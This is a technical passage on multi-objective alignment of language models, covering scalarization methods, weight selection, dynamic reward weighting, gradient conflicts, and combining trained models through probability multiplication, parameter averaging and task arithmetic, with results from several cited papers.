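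A weighted sum can't score C above all the others because C's scores are an average of theirs: 40% of A, 40% of B and 20% of D. C's total is therefore the same average of their totals, which can't exceed the highest of them. Geometrically, C lies inside the convex hull of the other three. This limit comes from adding up the scores linearly, so allowing negative weights wouldn't remove it.

A point on the front is supported if it maximizes some weighted sum with non-negative weights. A and B are supported and C is not. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection as sweeping a flat surface across the space of scores. With two objectives, the surface is a straight line on which all points have the same weighted total, and the selected policy is the last one the line touches as the total rises. The line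 always passes C before it has reached both A and B. If C scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would lie beyond the segment from A to B, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

### What signed weights select instead

Signed weights reach other parts of the hull's boundary. With weights of −1 and −1, A and B score −1, C scores −0.8 and D scores 0, so D wins even though C is better on both objectives. Unanimity rules this out when all weights are positive.

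Selecting a dominated outcome is a mistake if the listed scores measure what the developer cares about, but it may not be if the scores are biased. In the running example, the padded answer dominates the short one, yet the weights (−1, 2) rightly select the short one. Negative weights can thus correct for biased scores, but they can't reach compromises like C.

### Mixing policies

C is on the front only because the developer has to choose one of the four policies. If the developer instead tosses a coin before each response and uses A for heads and B for tails, the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives. If the developer can mix A and B in any proportion, the front is the straight line from A to B, which does not include C.

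The same works for any two policies, since mixing them in different proportions produces every point on the line between their average scores. The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, so every point on its front is supported. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Lu, Herman and Yu that covers tasks with many steps. If later rewards count for less and the policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, the achievable averages still form a convex set and linear weights are enough.

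When the front is straight, any $w$ below one half selects B and any $w$ above it selects A. At exactly one half, all mixtures of A and B tie, so no weights single out (0.5, 0.5).

A KL penalty removes the ties. We can count the penalty as part of each objective:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r_i(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these objectives is the usual weighted reward with a single penalty. The average reward of a mixture is the average of the two policies' rewards, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it follows that

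$$J_i\big(\lambda\pi + (1-\lambda)\pi'\big) \ge \lambda J_i(\pi) + (1-\lambda)J_i(\pi').$$

A mixture of two different policies does strictly better on every objective than the corresponding point on the line between their scores, so the front bulges outwards. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of argument to show that each set of simplex weights has a unique optimum and that every point on the front is the optimum for some weights. For tasks with many steps, the paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, because the penalized problem is convex in those terms.

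Suppose A always gives one response, B always gives another, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training gives A's response a probability of $\sigma\big((2w-1)/0.1\big)$. This is 50% at $w = 0.5$ and 73% at $w = 0.55$, so different weights produce different intermediate mixtures. With $\beta = 1$, weights on the simplex give only probabilities from 27% to 73%. This range is the whole Pareto front if the penalty counts as part of each objective, but it excludes the most one-sided mixtures.

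### When the gap remains

These arguments assume that training can produce any mixture. A network with limited capacity might be able to learn A or B but not a random choice between them. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version of this problem in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, using two-layer linear networks that learn several prediction tasks at once. When the layer shared by the tasks was too narrow, weighted sums could not in general reach every point on the front. This is probably a smaller obstacle for large language models, which already produce varied responses. A developer can also produce the mixture outside the model by randomly sending each request to one of two models.

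A more serious difficulty is that each user sees one response, not the average. Suppose someone asks how to treat a burn. Policy A gives detailed instructions without warnings, B only says to see a doctor, and C gives basic instructions with a warning. A coin toss between A and B scores higher on average than C on both helpfulness and caution, but no response it produces is both helpful and cautious.

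The KL penalty doesn't fix this. If all four policies stand for single responses that are equally likely under the reference model, equal weights with $\beta = 0.1$ give A and B a probability of about 42% each and C only 15%. The compromise would be the most likely response only if the reference model already favoured it strongly enough.

A developer who wants every response to be a compromise can add an objective that measures this, such as the lower of the two scores. C gets 0.4 on it and the other three get 0. With a weight of one third on each of the three objectives, C totals 0.4, while A and B each total about 0.33. The weighted sum now selects C because the new objective has moved it outside the convex hull of the others.

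### Chebyshev scalarization

Another option is to replace the weighted sum. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) looks for the policy with the smallest value of

$$\max_i \; w_i\,\big|z_i - f_i(\pi)\big|,$$

where $f_i(\pi)$ is the policy's score on objective $i$ and $z_i$ is an ideal score, usually set slightly above the best score found so far. The formula measures how far the policy falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps only the largest.

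With an ideal point of (1, 1), C has the smallest shortfall of the four policies whenever $w_1$ is between 0.375 and 0.625, which includes equal weights. The result for the coin toss depends on whether the developer applies the formula to average scores or to individual responses.

| Policy | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Shortfall of the average scores (lower is better) | Average shortfall of the responses (lower is better) |
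|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the last column, each policy again stands for a single response. The formula selects the coin toss when applied to average scores. Linear weights can reach it too, but only in a tie. When applied to each response, the formula selects C, which linear weights on these two objectives can't select.

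In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared both kinds of scalarization in small games. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The front in their version has ten points and curves inwards, so the points between the extremes are unsupported. They trained a Q-learning agent, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, with 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which tracks all the undominated outcomes and needs no weights.

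| Method | Points found (of 10) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that a method's outcomes match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. It is often used to judge how well a method covers the front, but here linear weights got 97% of the maximum while missing eight of the ten points.

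The front curves inwards because it includes only fixed routes. With linear weights, the agent found a quick treasure worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and a distant one worth 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64 (later rewards and penalties count for less). With Chebyshev scalarization, it usually also found one worth 1.96 with a penalty of 4.10. An agent that went for the distant treasure about 5% of the time and the quick one otherwise would also average 1.96, but with an average penalty of only 1.42. The intermediate treasure is therefore useful mainly to someone who wants a predictable result from a single trip.

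Chebyshev's advantage disappeared in Four-Room, a game with three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. Linear weights reached a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for Chebyshev, and found about three more solutions. Pareto Q-learning's tables would have been too large to use.

Chebyshev scores are also awkward to train on. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, sample responses and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. With a strict maximum, only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects a response's score, so improving any other objective doesn't raise the score. When another objective's weighted shortfall becomes the largest, the training signal switches abruptly. A smooth version of the formula lets every objective affect the score and gives the worst one the most influence.

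In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the smooth version with PPO to train an agent that distributes a city's resources among competing demands, with the desired weights as part of its input. The agent struggled when the front was non-convex and broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until the agent had produced more than five units, and the agent often stopped short of that, wasting resources that could have served the other objective. Neighbouring points on such a front can also require very different allocations, so the agent has to learn to change its allocation a lot when the weights change a little. The smooth version was still the most robust of the four methods they compared on the hardest problems of this kind.

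### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

Even if every point on the front is supported, a developer can train only a limited number of models and has to choose their weights. Das and Dennis (1997) explained why evenly spaced weights often give clustered outcomes. Weights $w$ and $1-w$ select the point where the front has a slope of $-w/(1-w)$, so equal steps in the weights don't correspond to equal steps along the front. Where the front is nearly straight, a tiny change in the weights can move the selected point a long way, while at a sharp bend, many different weights select almost the same point.

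In the example with two responses and $\beta = 0.1$, five evenly spaced weights produce roughly three different models:

| Weight on $r_1$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A's response | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% | 100% |

To get probabilities of 25% and 75%, the developer would need weights of about 0.445 and 0.555.

Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the outcome moves along the front as $w$ changes. For a single prompt, the speed is

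$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2).$$

The variance is high when the trained model splits its probability between responses with very different trade-offs. In the example, the outcome changes about 34 times as fast at $w = 0.5$ as at $w = 0.25$.

For a real language model, the speed is unknown in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model on each for a limited number of steps, and measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes. It then picks new weights that should make these distances equal and continues training from the existing models. Suppose the weights 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 give distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the outcomes moved at a constant speed between neighbouring weights, the new middle weights would be about 0.43 and 0.57. SURF uses a smooth curve for this estimate and moves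 the weights only part of the way to their new values each time, because the measurements are noisy.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. For the same amount of training, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes averaged 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. This ratio varied a lot between evaluations, which each used only 64 prompts, but SURF also reduced another measure of uneven spacing by more than half.

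Kim and colleagues instead designed their method, PALM, to find a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every user with simplex weights. Training models at evenly spaced weights can badly serve users who put a small weight on some objective. With a spacing of 0.1, a user with weights (0.95, 0.05) might get a model trained for (0.9, 0.1), which gives the second objective twice the weight the user does.

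To avoid this, PALM sets one weight to 1 and picks each of the others from the values

$$0,\ \alpha,\ \alpha(1+\mu),\ \alpha(1+\mu)^2,\ \dots,\ 1.$$

PALM builds sets of weights for each objective in turn, using values that grow by a constant factor, and divides each set by its sum. The values are close together near zero, where small differences matter most in relative terms. PALM then gets a model for each set of weights and keeps just enough models to serve every set almost optimally.

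For $d$ objectives, Kim and colleagues prove that the number of models is at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{2}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}.$$

The limit doesn't depend on the number of users, but it can be very large. For three objectives with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is about 26,600 models, and even then the guarantee allows a loss of up to 40% plus a fixed amount. The losses in the experiments were much smaller. The table shows the largest percentage loss among the weights tested.

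| Task | Models | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two objectives | 4 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 54% |
| Assistant, three objectives | 3 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Assistant, three objectives | 5 | 1.5% | 14.3% | 31% |

For these tasks, the experiments approximated the trained models with a method that needs less compute and combines models as they generate text. The safety task also shows that evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant model. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) gave almost the same answer, that it isn't wrong. PALM instead chose (0.70, 0.30), and that model answered that people generally consider it wrong.

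SURF spreads models evenly along the front, while PALM adds a model only if some user's weighted total would otherwise be too low. For the four policies without a KL penalty, PALM could stop at A and B, because one of the two is optimal for any simplex weights. That would leave a user who wants C without a suitable model.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues suggest changing the weights during training, since some objectives are easy to improve and stop needing attention early on. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

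One of the two methods keeps the developer's weights fixed and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, using a higher number when the latest version of the model has increased the hypervolume of the results so far. This changes the strength of training but not the mix of objectives. Standard GRPO cancels a common factor like this, so the small differences reported with GRPO may be noise.

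Their other method changes the mix. It compares the gradients of the objectives, which are the directions in which the model's parameters should move to improve each one. The influence of objective $i$ is

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k.$$

An objective's influence $I_i$ is large when its own gradient is large and when improving it also helps the other objectives. The update multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta/\mu$ sets the speed of adjustment, and then divides all the weights by their sum. If two objectives with equal weights have influences of 3 and −0.5 and $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, the weight on the first rises from 0.5 to about 0.59.

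This method was compared with three fixed settings, which gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 and split the rest equally among the other objectives. RLOO and REINFORCE are two other policy-gradient algorithms.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | fixed | 0.830–0.836 | 831–861 | 0.948–0.960 |
| GRPO | changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
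| REINFORCE | fixed | 0.755–0.764 | 1,336–1,375 | 0.825–0.850 |
| REINFORCE | changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | fixed | 0.815–0.830 | 824–1,100 | 0.905–0.940 |
| RLOO | changing | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. Changing the weights clearly helped in this comparison, but other training settings may matter just as much. In the experiment with the first method, which used a constant learning rate, GRPO with fixed weights reached an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost identical to the best result with changing weights.

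Whether a point on the front is supported depends on which average scores are achievable, not on how complicated the relation is between a language model's parameters and its scores. Lu and colleagues motivate their approach by arguing that this relation is highly non-convex and that fixed weights miss non-convex parts of the front. But a complicated relation can make a good model hard to find even if that model is the optimum for some fixed weights. The experiments don't distinguish between fixed weights missing a point because it is unsupported and missing it because the model is hard to find. The changing weights stayed on the simplex throughout.

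### When one objective improves at another's expense

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, including linear weights, smooth Chebyshev scalarization and the gradient-based weights just described. It used the same three objectives on mathematics problems, and counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved.

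Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the only objective it hurt. Eighteen of these runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only linear weights caused interference. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 with gradient-based weights on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, while Qwen3-8B-Base improved on all three objectives. Changing weights may therefore have succeeded in the 2025 study partly because it used a Qwen3 model.

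Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone to check whether the other objectives had caused the drop. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three objectives with linear weights. Other tasks showed similar drops. One model's programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

Such a result can occur even when the weighted sum is maximized. With equal weights, a loss of 0.14 in accuracy increases the sum if clarity gains more than 0.14. The developer may have chosen weights that don't reflect how much accuracy matters.

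Lu and Jiang also derive when a small training step improves an objective. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the size of the step, then for each prompt

$$\text{change in } r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

where the second form is for linear weights. An objective improves if the responses that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.06 with conciseness. With equal weights, the sum is $0.02 - 0.03 = -0.01$, so accuracy falls. Raising its weight to 0.7 gives $0.028 - 0.018 = 0.01$, so it rises.

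The rule matched the result on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. But it didn't explain the drops in mathematics accuracy, where fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance. The formula covers only one small step, and the combined effect of many steps can be different.

The COVER method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so some of the gain may have come just from giving accuracy more weight.

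Smooth Chebyshev scalarization didn't fail outright in these tests. It ended at an accuracy of 0.44 on the same model, but its responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. PAMA, which recalculates at every step how to combine the rewards, failed to learn on either Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base or Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It also did badly in the 2025 study, with an accuracy of about 0.36 on Qwen3-8B, though Lu and colleagues had to reimplement it because the original code wasn't public.

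### Conflicting gradients

Training signals for different objectives can also cancel each other. Suppose an action turned out 2 points better than expected on one objective and 1.5 points worse on another. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined signal is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, although the sizes of the two parts add up to 1.75. In simulated robot control, Ambadkar and colleagues found that cancellation removed 60–65% of the signal per update.

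Some cancellation is right, because an action that helps one objective and harms another should get a mixed assessment. But the paper's method, D³PO, keeps the signals separate for longer. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, and D³PO applies this limit to each objective before adding the weighted results. It also encourages the policy to behave differently when the requested weights differ. On a four-legged robot with two objectives, it reached a hypervolume more than twice that of the best competing method. D³PO still uses linear weights, so a weighted sum can reach the trade-offs that it found there and the other methods missed.

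*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the direction of each update. Its method, RACO, uses a separate DPO loss for each objective and starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_1g_1 + w_2g_2$. It then adds a correction, also a mixture of the gradients, which favours the objective that would otherwise improve least. To keep the correction from outweighing the user's priorities, RACO caps each objective's share in it at the user's weight for that objective. If the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the correction would use (0.3, 0.7), RACO lowers the second share to 0.2.

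One test of RACO used about 93,000 pairs of summaries, with one objective for quality and another for brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. With unequal weights, plain weighted DPO generally improved the favoured objective and harmed the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also gave the best trade-offs across five weight settings on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

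GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers on safety data with those of two other methods on four models. RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and 47% to 71% with equal weights.

RACO aims only at points that a weighted sum can also reach, so its advantage doesn't come from where it aims. The correction's length is always a fixed fraction, less than one, of the length of $g_0$, so the two can never cancel completely and the updates stop only when $g_0$ is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is a critical point of the original weighted loss, where no small change in the parameters would improve the loss to first order. A large network can have many such points, and real training usually stops before reaching one, so the route training takes can still considerably change the final model.

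## Combining trained models instead of rewards

Training a new model for every set of weights takes a lot of compute. An alternative that takes less is to train one model per objective and apply the weights to the finished models, either to their output probabilities or to their parameters. If the models are optimal, weighting their probabilities gives exactly the same result as weighting the rewards. Weighting their parameters only approximates that result, sometimes badly.

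### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose each model $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own reward $r_i$, and all of them had the same reference model and the same KL penalty. Then

$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{r_i(y)/\beta} = Z_i\,\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The optimum for the weighted reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_i \big(e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\big)^{w_i}$. Substituting the expression on the right and dropping the constants $Z_i$ gives

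$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The formula holds for weights of any sign and any sum. If the weights sum to one, the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, so the developer does not need the reference model. With weights of (1, 1), the formula becomes $\pi_1\pi_2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

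In the running example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the short answer and the padded answer equally often. The table shows the two trained models and two combinations of them.

| Answer | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.7% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Padded | 95.3% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 26.9% |

The log-odds of the padded answer are 3 and 1 for the two models, 2 for their average and −1 for the signed combination. These equal the reward differences given earlier, so the bias interval applies here too. The formula also can't reach unsupported points, because it gives the same policy as training on a weighted sum.

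A negative weight divides by a model's probability, so the weights (−1, 2) give each response a score of $\pi_2^2/\pi_1$, which can be very large when $\pi_1$ is tiny. Suppose there is also a nonsensical response with a probability of $10^{-5}$ under the second model and $10^{-8}$ under the first. Its score is 0.01, compared with about 1.5 for the short answer and 0.56 for the padded one, so the combined model produces it about 0.5% of the time. If the first model's probability were $10^{-10}$, the score would be 1 and about a third of the output would be nonsense.

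Nobody would notice the difference between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-10}$ in the first model's own behaviour, and training barely constrains probabilities this small. With equal weights, the nonsense would be negligible in both cases.

### Multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula during generation. At each step, every model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the method combines them and picks the token with the highest result. This is only an approximation because the formula applies to complete responses. An opening word can be likely under every model even though each of its continuations is likely under only one. The models can differ in size, but they must share a vocabulary and all run at once.

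In one test, Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and compared their method with averaging the models' parameters. At equal weights, their method got a weighted score of 0.44 and parameter averaging got 0.39. Parameter averaging did better for three of the ten mixtures tested, and all three gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

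They also compared the method with training directly on the weighted reward. Direct training gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour, while the combined models generally did better at summarizing Reddit posts. If direct training had found the exact optimum, the combined models could at best have matched it on the penalized objective. But these scores leave out the KL penalty, so a higher score may partly come from moving further from the reference model.

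Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter programming model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general response quality.

| Model or weights (programming, safety, quality) | Programming | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming model | 41.7 | 49.1 | 33 | 5 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
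| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 22.0 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.1 | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 |

With nearly equal weights, the combination scored higher on reasoning and lower on programming than any of the three separate models. This is consistent with the bias interval, which limits the log-odds between two responses. A test score depends on those log-odds in a complicated way, so it can fall outside the range of the separate models' scores.

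Shi and colleagues also combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, giving harmlessness a negative weight.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (3, −2) | (4, −3) | (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

The responses became steadily more harmful, as intended, and the published samples stayed mostly readable. Applying the same weights to the parameters made the model repeat a single word from (3, −2) onwards. In this test, signed weights kept the text readable much better when applied to probabilities than to parameters. The experiment didn't measure the danger from tiny probabilities, which follows from the formula.

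### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model, fine-tune a copy of it for each reward, and average the copies' parameters $\theta_i$ with weights on the simplex:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i.$$

The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the copies, and a user can change the weights without further training.

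A network's behaviour isn't a linear function of its parameters, though. Suppose a model's length bias is the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The starting model has $a = b = 1$, one fine-tuned copy has parameters (3, 1), and the other has (1, 3). Both copies have a length bias of 3. If the weights acted on rewards or probabilities and summed to one, the combined bias would also be 3, whatever their signs. Acting on parameters, they give something else:

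| Weights | Parameters $(a, b)$ | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | (−1, 5) | −5 |

The average has a larger bias than either copy, and the signed combination strongly prefers short answers even though both copies prefer long ones. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that combined changes can interact and produce behaviour that simple linear models don't predict.

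The errors shrink quickly when the copies stay close to the starting model. If fine-tuning had changed the parameters only a tenth as much, to (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2), both copies would have a bias of 1.2 and the averaged model would have a bias of 1.21. The error falls from 1 to 0.01 because it grows with the square of the distance. This is why the method needs a shared starting model. Shi and colleagues point out that if the copies differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is exactly equivalent to combining their next-token probabilities.

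They also show that averaging can be fragile. The attention layers of a language model multiply two sets of parameters together, so reversing the signs of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. When they did this to the last two layers of one model, averaging it with another worked much worse. In the example above, (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both have a length bias of 3, but their average, (0, 0), has none.

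### The right mixture of parameters

Even when averaging works well, the best weights for the parameters can differ from the weights on the rewards. Rame and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best model:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\lVert\theta - \theta_i\rVert^2.$$

Setting the gradient of the weighted reward to zero gives

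$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\eta_i\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i\eta_i}.$$

If the first reward falls three times as fast as the second, the best model for equally weighted rewards is 75% the first model and 25% the second. The formula also covers signed weights. With $\eta_1 = \eta_2$ and weights (−1, 2), the best model is $2\theta_2 - \theta_1$, the same signed combination of the parameters. With the same weights but $\eta_1 = 3$ and $\eta_2 = 1$, the denominator is −1 and there is no best model, because the weighted reward keeps rising as the parameters move away. Whether signed weights cause this problem therefore depends on the pair of objectives.

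In a more realistic version, each reward is more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and no single pair of averaging weights suits every parameter. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose the rewards have equal weights and each model beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. If the two rewards' sensitivities to any parameter differ by at most a factor of two, the loss is at most about 3% of that margin, and for a factor of ten it is at most about 17%. These bounds assume quadratic rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, the best model for a weighted reward may not be among the parameter averages.

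### How well averaging worked

Rame and colleagues compared parameter averages with models trained directly on weighted rewards. They tested both methods on summaries by Llama-7B, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy, and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Direct training did better on news articles (0.340 versus 0.367), and averaging did better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186). Averaging needed only two training runs, while direct training needed one for each set of weights.

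Averaging worked best when the rewards were similar. With two rewards for the beauty of generated images, averages that put 10% or 20% of the weight on the model trained on the second reward beat the model trained on the first reward, as measured by the first reward. When a third reward penalized unsafe images, direct training did better than averaging on all three rewards together. The third reward conflicted with the other two because the safety detector flagged low-quality images less often.

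Shi and colleagues ran an experiment that can be used to check whether an average stays within the range of its parts. They trained three versions of Mistral-7B, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and combined them with equal weights. They repeated this with four measures of distance from the reference model. The table shows the verbosity scores.

| Distance measure | Three separate models | Parameter average | Combined probabilities |
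|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 44.4–44.9 | 41.9 | 45.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 44.6–45.6 | 42.3 | 46.0 |
| 0.3-divergence | 43.8–44.6 | 37.5 | 44.2 |
| 0.5-divergence | 35.2–45.2 | 33.6 | 44.5 |

The parameter average was less verbose and scored lower on complexity than each of the three models it combined, every time. Its helpfulness stayed within their range with the first three distance measures, but with the 0.5-divergence it was 58.4, compared with 61.9 to 63.0 for the separate models.

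These scores are for ordinary responses, and measuring a length bias would require pairs of equally good answers of different lengths. The claim that parameter averaging can increase, reduce or remove a shared bias is therefore an inference from these results and from how networks work. A developer who averages parameters would need to measure the bias of the finished model.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

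Parameters can also have negative weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting change from the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = (1+\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{toxic}}.$$

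The weights on the two models sum to one, and the toxic model's weight is negative. $\lambda$ was chosen using separate validation data. Each model was then tested on how often it wrote toxic text and how well it predicted ordinary text, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
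| Toxic change subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0% | over $10^{10}$ |

Subtracting the weight change learned from toxic comments reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did, and raised perplexity only slightly. Training the model directly against toxic comments left it unable to write coherent text. Adding a random weight change of the same size had no visible effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

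However, a fine-tuning change usually contains more than the unwanted behaviour. Training on toxic comments also teaches a model about comments in general, and subtracting the whole change can remove that knowledge too. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) found that subtracting the whole change produced by training on toxic text lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

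One method looks for directions in parameter space that several fine-tuning changes have in common. It projects a direction onto the space covered by each change in turn, and counts the direction as shared if it comes through almost unchanged. A direction that shrinks a lot belongs to only some of the changes. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic change reduced toxicity by 47% on the ToxiGen benchmark and preserved general performance.

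With two biased models, the useful part may be the one they share. If both became wordier after fine-tuning on different tasks, the shared part could contain the wordiness along with useful skills. The method sorts changes by where they occur in the parameters, so it can't separate a shared bias from a shared skill.

### Decorrelating the changes

In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the overlap during training. Their method, MVA, first trains a model for one value, such as helpfulness. It then trains a model for the next value, adding a penalty if its parameter changes are statistically related to the earlier ones. The penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships.

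MVA then adds the changes $\theta_i$ to the base model,

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i\theta_i, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le 1,$$

without requiring the weights to sum to one. It tries many sets of weights and keeps the models that no other candidate dominates on validation data. Xu and colleagues call this extrapolation because it goes beyond the average of the separate models. If two changes are perpendicular and have length 1, weights of one half give a combined change of length 0.71, while weights of (1, 1) give 1.41. The direction is the same, but the model moves twice as far from the base model.

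When the parameter changes are small, doubling them has roughly the same effect as doubling the weights on the rewards, which may explain how MVA can improve several objectives at once. MVA never uses negative weights, so it can't subtract a behaviour.

An ablation with Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data tested the two steps separately, using reward models to score the results.

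| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
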